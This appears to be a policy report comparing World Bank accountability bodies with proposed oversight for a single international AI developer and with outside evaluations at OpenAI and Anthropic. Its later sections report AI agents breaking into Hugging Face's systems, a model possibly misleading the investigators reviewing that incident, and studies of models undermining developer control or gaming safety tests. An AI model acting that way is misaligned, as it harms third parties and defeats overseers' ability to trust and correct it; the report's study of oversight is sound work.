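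This matches what happened with Narmada and Qinghai, where the complainants had support from the United States. But it also means some of the effect may come from the powerful states. If they already disliked a type of project, the Bank might have lent less for it even without a complaint.

A change in lending is not necessarily an improvement. *Caught in the Middle* (Buntaine, 2011), a dissertation on four development banks, drew on 960 project evaluations, 174 evaluations of wider programs, 74 complaints and interviews with 54 staff members. It found that the banks' monitoring and evaluation systems had not given staff a reason to move money from projects that did badly to ones that did well. Staff used the information when it helped them get future projects approved faster, for example by showing which projects would probably face delays because the borrowing country could not manage the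 environmental damage.

A bank that learns in this way may avoid difficult projects instead of doing them better. That protects the bank, and it protects local people if the project never happens, but it helps them much less if their government pays for the project with other money, as China said it would in Qinghai.

### Which complaints succeed?

*The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*, a draft paper by Graham and Zvobgo (2018), has the most detailed statistics on complaints. It covers 239 complaints to the Inspection Panel and the CAO that had closed by May 2017, including those the two bodies had rejected as ineligible. About 42 percent of Panel complaints and 61 percent of CAO complaints led to some positive outcome.

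Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because a formal acknowledgment of harm counts as a positive outcome. More than a third of all complaints led to the project being changed or cancelled, and 15 percent led to compensation. The researchers counted compensation once it was promised in response to the complaint, so the 15 percent may include cases where people never received anything.

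Complaints did better when a nongovernmental organization (NGO) had filed or signed them, and when at least one complainant was an indigenous community. The table gives the estimated chance of each outcome, adjusted for the type and size of the project, the region and the alleged harm.

| Outcome | Without an NGO | With an NGO | No indigenous community | Indigenous community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
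| Formal acknowledgment of harm | 28% | 37%* | 26% | 46% |
| Project changed or stopped | 32% | 47% | 30% | 64% |
| Compensation promised | 7.5% | 25% | 13% | 23%* |

\* The difference could be due to chance.

Graham and Zvobgo suggest that indigenous communities do better because the World Bank has stricter rules for projects that affect them, so staff break those rules more often. Their published article, *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights* (Zvobgo and Graham, 2020), extends this reasoning to people displaced by a project and to severe environmental damage, for which the Bank also has special policies. If they are right, a high success rate partly reflects how demanding the rules are.

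Two other results in the draft are less encouraging. The more money the Bank had committed to a project, the less likely a complaint was to change it. Compensation was also less likely when the complaint blamed the Bank itself for the harm. This second result is worrying because a complaint mechanism exists to deal with the Bank's own conduct, although complaints that blame the Bank may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

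*Can Quasi-Judicial Bodies at the World Bank Provide Justice in Human Rights* (Ta and Graham, 2019), which used the same data, found no completed complaint case in which the people or organizations accused of causing harm were punished. Ta and Graham knew of only one exception, the Ugandan road project, and that case was still open when they stopped collecting data.

The NGO figures are the easiest to misread, because NGOs may succeed more by picking strong complaints than by winning weak ones. NGOs told the researchers that they choose their cases. A Ukrainian environmental group, for instance, telephoned people who might have suffered harm, asked them for evidence and visited the site before supporting a complaint.

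Suppose 40 of 100 complaints are strong and 60 are weak. Half of the strong complaints and a tenth of the weak ones succeed, whether or not an NGO helps. NGOs take on 30 strong complaints and 10 weak ones. They win 16 of their 40 cases, or 40 percent. Complainants on their own win 10 of the other 60, or 17 percent. NGO support makes no difference in this example, but it appears to more than double the chance of success.

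NGOs probably do make some difference. They told the researchers that they provide technical knowledge and put public pressure on the Bank. But the quality of the written complaints, such as whether they included data or named the policy the Bank had broken, explained little of the NGOs' advantage. That leaves selection and pressure as likely explanations, and the data cannot separate them.

### What counts as an outcome?

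Accountability Counsel runs a public database of complaints. In September 2025 its list of Inspection Panel cases, Accountability Console's *WB Inspection Panel*, contained 159 complaints. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Status | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Closed without outputs | 83 |
| Closed with outputs | 37 |
| Closed with outputs outside the process | 29 |
| Active or in monitoring | 10 |

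Of the 149 closed complaints, 44 percent therefore had outputs. This is close to Graham and Zvobgo's 42 percent, but the two figures measure different things and cover different years. An output may also do very little for the complainants. The list uses the label "closed with outputs" for both Arun III, where the Bank withdrew from a dam, and Singrauli, where the board limited the Panel to studying documents in Washington.

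The failures are also hard to interpret. Nine of the 83 complaints that closed without outputs concerned a single flood protection project on the Odra and Vistula rivers in Poland. Nine separate failed complaints about one project lower the success rate much more than one failed joint complaint would.

The list is also incomplete. It has no complaints filed after August 2023, and it leaves out the complaint about Ruaha National Park in Tanzania. It is useful for finding cases but can't show whether the Panel has become more or less effective in recent years.

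### Who gets a watchdog, and who influences it?

It is hard to measure what watchdogs achieve by comparing organizations that have them with those that don't, because organizations do not acquire them at random. In *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall (2025) followed 52 international institutions from 1960 to 2018 and scored the strength of their transparency rules, evaluation offices, complaint mechanisms, investigators, and arrangements for outsiders to take part in decisions.

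Lall found that an organization tended to adopt stronger mechanisms when more international NGOs worked in its field. About half of this relationship came from NGOs based in the organization's five most powerful member states. The relationship was stronger where governments found the organization's work hard to monitor, for example because it took place in distant villages. He uses these two factors to explain why the World Bank has strong versions of almost every mechanism, while the IMF has no complaint mechanism and the World Trade Organization has neither that nor an evaluation office.

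Earlier studies, including those by the political scientist Alexandru Grigorescu, focused more on traits of the member states, such as whether they were democracies. On either account, an organization with strong watchdogs probably also has governments or campaigners paying attention to it. If it behaves better than others, that attention, rather than the watchdogs, may be the reason.

Lall's scores also measure formal rules. A complaint mechanism gets a point each for existing, being independent of the organization's staff, promising confidentiality, forbidding retaliation and checking that remedies are carried out. The CAO's score would probably have stayed the same after the IFC's board overruled the CAO.

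Politics can also affect the evaluations that researchers use as data. Christopher Kilby and Katharina Michaelowa found that whether a borrowing country has a seat on the UN Security Council affects the ratings of its World Bank projects, and Honig and colleagues allowed for this in one of their checks. Evaluators may be treating countries on the Council differently, or the projects themselves may be different, perhaps because the Bank approved them in a hurry. Only the first explanation would mean that the evaluators lack independence.

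In *The Politics of Evaluation in International Organizations*, Vytautas Jankauskas and Steffen Eckhard use interviews and an analysis of reports to study evaluation across the UN system. They argue that governments and management compete mainly for control of the evaluation system, and that politics has less effect on the content of the reports. An outsider who looked for bias only in the finished reports could therefore miss most of it, because it may lie in the earlier choice of which subjects to evaluate.

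### Fewer complaints or less harm?

Even the simplest statistic, the number of complaints, is difficult to use as a measure of whether oversight changes behavior. People complain only if they have heard of the complaint mechanism, think it is worth the effort and are willing to risk retaliation, so they may not be representative of everyone a project has harmed. And no one records the harm that staff avoided because they feared a complaint.

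Suppose a bank finances 100 projects a year. Twenty of them cause serious harm, and people complain about one in four of those, so the bank receives five complaints. A few years later, it receives only two. At least three things could explain the drop.

| | Harmful projects | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
| Staff became more careful | 8 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
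| People lost trust in the process | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Harm doubled and trust collapsed | 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 |

A fall in complaints could mean that staff have become more careful, as the bank's president would probably tell the board, or that people have lost trust, as a campaign group would say. It is also consistent with the much worse explanation in the last row of the table.

If staff did become more careful, the watchdog prevented 12 harmful projects a year, but nobody can identify them. It has only two cases, and its cost per case has more than doubled. A board that judged it by its caseload might cut its funding when it was working best.

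Success rates have a similar problem. If two of the five original complaints brought a remedy, the success rate would be 40 percent, close to the Panel's. But only two of the 20 harmful projects, or 10 percent, would have led to any remedy for the people they harmed.

Complaint counts can change for reasons that have little to do with how an organization behaves. Accountability Console lists 16 Inspection Panel complaints in 2019 and four in 2020. Nine of the 16 came from the Polish flood project. Without that project, complaints fell from seven to four, in a year when the pandemic made it harder for villagers to meet and for campaigners to visit them. The CAO's count may soon fall too, even if loans become no safer for borrowers, because the IFC's board has told it not to accept new complaints about consumer protection in microfinance.

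### Which findings hold up?

These problems matter least for claims about what complaint mechanisms can do. Some complainants have won changes to projects and promises of compensation, and that is true however many other people never complained. It is less certain that the mechanism caused each change, as the Tanzanian case showed.

The finding about appeals also holds up fairly well. Honig and colleagues used nearly all the projects that the agencies had rated, whether or not anyone had requested documents about them. If staff avoided a mistake because they feared an appeal, the project's rating could improve even though nobody appealed. This is their study's main advantage over studies that count complaints. But a right to documents differs from a right to a remedy, so their result doesn't show that the Panel or the CAO improves projects in the same way.

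Buntaine and Lall, using different data, both found that pressure from campaigners matters more when it works through powerful states. We can't tell from any of this work how well a watchdog restrains an organization when those states want a project to go ahead.

The weakest conclusions treat complaint statistics as a measure of performance. The published figures can't show how much harm a complaint mechanism prevents, whether a fall in complaints is good news, or how much an NGO improves a particular complainant's chances. More complaints succeed at the CAO than at the Panel, but that doesn't show the CAO is better, because the two receive different kinds of complaints about different kinds of projects.

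Random checks would help with much of this. The invented bank's watchdog could inspect 20 of the 100 projects at random each year, whether or not anyone had complained. If it found serious harm at four, it could estimate that about 20 of the bank's projects were causing serious harm, and compare that with the number of complaints to see how often people stay silent. Such checks would be especially useful at a single AI developer, which researchers could not compare with any similar organization. One year's estimate would be rough, because the watchdog might by chance find two harmful projects or six, but several years of checks would show whether harm was falling.

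## What oversight is planned for a single international AI developer?

Several groups have published plans for an international AI laboratory. In the strictest versions, governments ban the most advanced AI on their own territory and jointly run the only organization allowed to build it.

Supporters of a single developer mainly want to end the race between companies and countries. Those that fear falling behind have little time to find out whether a new system is safe, whereas a developer without rivals could stop for several months and keep its lead. One set of models would also be easier to guard against theft. But whoever controlled the organization would control a technology that nobody else could match, so the plans need to specify who would oversee the organization.

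### Plans for a joint developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work people can do. Others could still build narrow AI, which handles a limited task such as reading X-rays. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and what laws would enforce it.

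*Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a means of "democratic oversight of advanced AI" and would have it maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies. The consortium would be the overseer, but it would also hold the most dangerous systems and the equipment for shutting them down, so someone else would have to notice if the consortium itself went wrong.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, divides the work differently. Countries would first pass laws imposing a 20-year ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. A commission would set the limits, a joint laboratory would do the research, and a tribunal would settle disputes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a similar division, with a political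 council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a laboratory and a way to settle disputes.

A separate monitoring agency is a better starting point than the UN's arrangement, in which investigators work under the Secretary-General. But separation protects the agency mainly from the laboratory's managers. The same governments would probably oversee both bodies, and they could pressure both if they wanted a result badly enough.

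The most detailed European plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would not create a monopoly. According to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, an earlier report on the idea said the laboratory should pursue a broad range of research instead of competing directly with the big AI companies. Under the plan, a board of member countries would guard the laboratory's mission, and two independent boards of experts would check whether its work stayed true to its goals and how it expanded and released its systems. The experts would provide "crucial guidance," but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

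| Plan | Who would be in charge | Checks on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The member states together | Emergency shutdown equipment, which the consortium itself would maintain |
| *A Narrow Path* | An international commission would set the limits | A tribunal for disputes |
| Forethought's plan | Governments, voting by their share of the investment | Kill switches for the founding members. The plan names no auditor, inspector or evaluation office |
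| CERN for AI | The member countries | Two independent expert boards, which give guidance |

The experts on the European boards would have about as much formal power as the IMF's evaluators, who also advise a board of governments. The laboratory's legal form could add another check. The Centre for Future Generations commissioned a legal analysis that considered making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research partnership. The EU's Court of Auditors examines these partnerships' accounts every year, so the laboratory would have an external auditor not chosen by its managers.

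### Forethought's draft treaty

The third plan in the table comes with treaty language, so it can be examined clause by clause. Forethought, a research group, calls the plan a work in progress in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, an organization countries founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer parallel than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

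The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that kept to the ban, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that shares bought by companies would carry no votes.

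Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as Forethought acknowledges. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company should build it, would need two thirds. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67 percent, just enough to make those decisions.

Under the plan's summary, two thirds of the founding members must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty leaves this condition out. Without it, the United States could make even major decisions by itself if companies bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale and the treaty counted only shares that carry votes. The United States would then have 52 of the 78 votes, which is exactly two thirds.

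Forethought proposes two safeguards against American control. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States. Engineers would also encrypt the finished models and split them among the founders, so nobody could use a complete copy unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty, and the summary does not say whether one government could use a kill switch without the others' consent.

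These safeguards would help if the United States tried to seize the project. They would be much less useful against an ordinary failure, such as managers who played down a bad test result. A government that suspected this could shut down a data center, but the plan gives it no inspector to check whether the suspicion was right. The World Bank's Inspection Panel has the opposite problem, since it can find out what went wrong but cannot stop the work.

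The draft defines a safe model as one that has been extensively tested, but does not specify who would test it. Member governments that train large models would have to accept oversight from the project, but no clause provides for oversight of the project itself. The draft therefore leaves open who would appoint an overseer, who the overseer would report to, what the overseer could see, and whether anyone could publish the findings.

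The board of governors could fill these gaps later. But the draft's examples of major decisions do not include choosing an overseer, dismissing one, or setting the overseer's budget. If the simple-majority rule applied, the United States could make all three decisions alone. At the World Bank, where its share of the vote is much smaller, it needs other members' votes.

Forethought expects that governments afraid of one another would insist on checks and balances. The treaty would also be interim, lasting until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members also started with provisional agreements, which they replaced in 1973. But a satellite network changed slowly enough for members to add controls over time, whereas the AI project would build its most dangerous systems during the interim period.

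Forethought suggests that the project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. What outsiders can see inside these companies today is therefore the best available evidence of what they might see inside the project.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

Most outside checks on AI companies have been tests of finished or nearly finished models. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has carried out many of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered AI speeding up AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But companies have sometimes controlled what METR could publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to disclose that OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of the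 write-up.

The next month, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into computer systems. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

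OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the conditions they worked under in unusual detail. The agreement let them answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, about what the agents had done and why. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated it and what the company planned to do next. In the terms used for the World Bank, they could study the harm but could not carry out a compliance review.

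The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI. At first they received about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 over six days. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra material greatly improved the report, they write, and OpenAI deserves credit for providing it. But they could not search the company's systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to keep agreeing to their requests.

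The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, because three people could not read that many records in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and other copies of it had taken part in the incident. The investigators found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

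OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The investigators say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone next time, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel have much less reason to soften a report, because the Bank's managers cannot respond to a harsh one by keeping the Panel out of the next case.

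### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies for long periods. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access." *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors ten days after Altman's pledge, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

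Publication soon became the main dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could say because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since an explanation of why a model is dangerous may also show how the company built it. On October 14 METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

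Anthropic accepted much of this the next day. It gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR and three other organizations:

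- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception.
- METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error.
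- Goodfire would examine the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator | People and time | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | About 1,300 agent records and any other data OpenAI agreed to supply | What OpenAI did not redact |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
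| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data and flagged behavior, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and their results, and approved staff | Its findings, except about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

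Under OpenAI's arrangement, evaluators' access to staff is far from employee-like. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. The IMF's evaluators, by contrast, approach staff individually without telling the staff's managers.

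Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that her department had skipped a safety test, and no document proved it, OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. That is a real protection, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

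In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger TheZvi welcomes the work and calls the four organizations good choices, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. TheZvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation also see the terms as a retreat. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. The firings gave them a grievance, but could also make other employees cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

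Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

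Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger, but METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Caution is justified on that subject because a careless report could help someone make a weapon, but the company could also use the rule to hide an embarrassing finding.

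Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it. For the same reason, the World Bank limits what its accounting firm may sell it.

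### Access by invitation and access by right

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors who work permanently inside the largest banks. The work is similar, but a bank cannot choose its supervisor, negotiate what the supervisor may examine or end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. METR and Apollo are at the companies by invitation, so a company's leaders can withdraw even generous access, and an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be tactful.

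The White House accord of September 2026 has not changed this. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to have independent external auditors, but the accord is voluntary. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI therefore chose both the assessors and the assessments it counts towards its promise.

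Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the law will require developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Companies will still hire their own auditors, who may hope for repeat business, and the public will see only the summaries.

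The law also depends on skilled auditors, and the field is very new. AVERI, an organization that supported the Illinois bill, started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defined four levels of assurance and argued that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind has since helped test a way of evaluating a model without showing Google the evaluator's questions. This would keep a company from preparing its model for the test, and it moves a little control over which cases are tested from the company to the evaluator.

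None of the outside evaluators has an announced power to stop a company's work. The clearest example of such a power is inside OpenAI, where a safety committee can delay a model's release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. The group found this encouraging but noted that outsiders know little about when or why the committee acted. The outside evaluators can tell the public more than the committee can.

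A government agency could have both powers. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared the agency to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects new aircraft before they may carry passengers.

Courts and regulators can already demand documents that an invited evaluator would have to request. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of AI companies. But these powers apply only to organizations that are subject to national law. If the founders of a single AI developer gave it the full immunity that the UN has, California could not sue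 it and Illinois could not make it hire an auditor. These powers might still apply to the companies it employed, unless the founders extended the immunity to contractors.

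## Would such a watchdog work on an AI monopoly?

The World Bank, the IMF and the UN designed their watchdogs for loans, economic policies and staff misconduct. Misconduct investigations would carry over fairly well to an AI laboratory, because a manager who takes bribes leaves much the same evidence there as in a bank. Complaint procedures, compliance reviews, evaluations and audits would all need changes.

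### Who would complain?

A complaint mechanism depends on people knowing they have been harmed and being able to work out who harmed them, as the Cambodian borrowers could. In The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog's findings* (2026), a family describes a visit from a loan officer. The lender, Amret, confirmed that the officer had suggested their 14-year-old daughter start working to help repay the loan.

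Few people could give such an account of a single AI developer. A model with a hidden fault harms nobody until it acts, and the riskiest models would probably be ones the developer had not released. Outsiders already know little about such models. The AI systems that are speeding up Anthropic's research are unreleased and internal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

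Some victims would notice a problem, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but the developer's own employees would usually notice first. The complaint mechanism would therefore have to work more like a whistleblower office than like the Inspection Panel. A single employee should be able to start a case, without having to raise the problem with her managers first.

A complainant would also need protection. The World reports that Eang Vuthy, who heads one of the two groups behind the complaint in Cambodia, faced a criminal charge of incitement while the CAO was investigating there. Only two families have accepted the help that the IFC offered after its board overruled the CAO. Others said they no longer trusted the IFC to be fair.

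An engineer who reported wrongdoing at the only AI developer might lose her profession as well as her job, because nobody else could lawfully employ her to do the same work. Her government might also prosecute her for revealing secrets, so the founding treaty would have to protect her from both her managers and the member states.

### Rules that a reviewer can apply

Reviewers can check compliance only if a rule is precise enough for them to tell whether it has been broken. Anthropic had written down an "early warning threshold" for AI that speeds up AI research, so outsiders could check whether its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, because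 a developer can cross the threshold without creating much danger.

Precise rules are still rare in this field. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science behind it. According to Cotra, companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good test score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

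If its rules were vague, a single AI developer could easily repeat the dispute over whether the IFC's policy protected borrowers. Settling what the rules mean before work starts would help. Before a training run (the long computation that produces a model), managers could state in writing which rules apply and which test results would make them stop. If the watchdog read a rule differently, an outside panel could have 30 days to decide, and the stricter reading would apply until then. Managers could still choose weak tests, but they could not reinterpret the rules after seeing the results.

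### Fifty-two months

Even a clear rule does little good if the decision comes too late. The CAO received the Cambodian complaint on February 10, 2022, and the IFC's board decided the case on June 23, 2026, just over 52 months later. The dates in the CAO's case record show how that time was spent.

| Stage | Months, rounded |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the complaint was eligible | 2 |
| Assessing it and exploring mediation | 7 |
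| Deciding whether to investigate | 7 |
| Management's request for the board to review that decision | 1.5 |
| Investigating | 26.5 |
| Waiting for the board's decision | 8 |

This was not unusually slow. The CAO received another complaint from Cambodia, about the IFC's investment in a bank, in June 2018 and finished investigating it more than 77 months later, in November 2024. The microfinance complaint also came well after the first warnings. According to Human Rights Watch, people had raised concerns about debt and predatory lending in Cambodia as early as 2016.

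AI can change a great deal in 52 months. METR tracks AI progress with the "time horizon," the length of task a model is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would double about 12 times in the 1,594 days the Cambodian case lasted, making the tasks roughly 4,000 times longer. At the slower rate METR found for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 196.5 days, it would double about eight times, making the tasks roughly 250 times longer.

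METR's results for individual models are in the same range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do tasks of about 12 hours. That is 1,440 times as long. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the true multiple could be from 600 to nearly 8,000.

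These figures come mostly from self-contained software tasks that a computer can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that success half the time is a low bar. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

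A model that can do tasks 4,000 times longer is also not 4,000 times more dangerous. Part of the CAO's delay came from tracing harm through 13 investments in a distant country. Inspectors inside a laboratory would not have to do that.

The comparison is therefore too rough to show how much risk would build up during an inquiry. It does show that the developer would probably have replaced the model long before a watchdog working at the CAO's pace reached a decision. A watchdog would have a little over four months to finish within one doubling at the faster rate, which is feasible for a well-prepared team already on site. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks.

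Evaluations would have the most trouble keeping up, since they look back by design. The IMF's have taken 23 months on average, long enough for more than five doublings. An evaluation office could work faster if it collected predictions in advance. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own account, quoted by TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

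An evaluation office could collect such forecasts before every training run and compare them with the results a few days after the run ended. After ten runs, the members would know how often managers had been surprised and by how much. This would help them decide whether to allow the eleventh run, whereas a careful history of the first run would not help if it appeared two years later.

### Who would know enough to audit it?

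A bank auditor can learn the business at other banks. But if only one organization could lawfully build the most advanced AI, nearly everyone who understood the work would be a current or former employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. People with both qualities are already hard to find. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to the passages TheZvi quotes. METR can at least maintain its skills by testing models from several companies, whereas a monopoly's auditors would have only that company to learn from.

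Copying the Inspection Panel's employment rules could make the shortage worse. A former Panel member can never work for the World Bank Group but can work for other banks. If there were only one AI developer, the same ban would end every inspector's career in the field, so few good researchers would take the job. A lifetime ban makes sense for the watchdog's leaders, who decide what to investigate and publish. A waiting period of a few years and a secure career inside the watchdog might be enough for its engineers.

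Inspectors who stay for many years may grow too close to the people they check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and normally moves them to another plant after seven years at most. A single AI developer might have only one main site, so the watchdog would have to rotate inspectors between teams, which is weaker protection.

### What could it publish?

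Anthropic gave METR's investigators unusually deep access. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that full publication could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, because a detailed explanation of why research is speeding up would help other developers speed up theirs.

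A watchdog's report can be useful even when some information stays secret. Earlier in 2026, METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the removals it noted, the companies took out nothing important to its conclusions. A watchdog can probably describe how a model misbehaved without explaining how to build the model.

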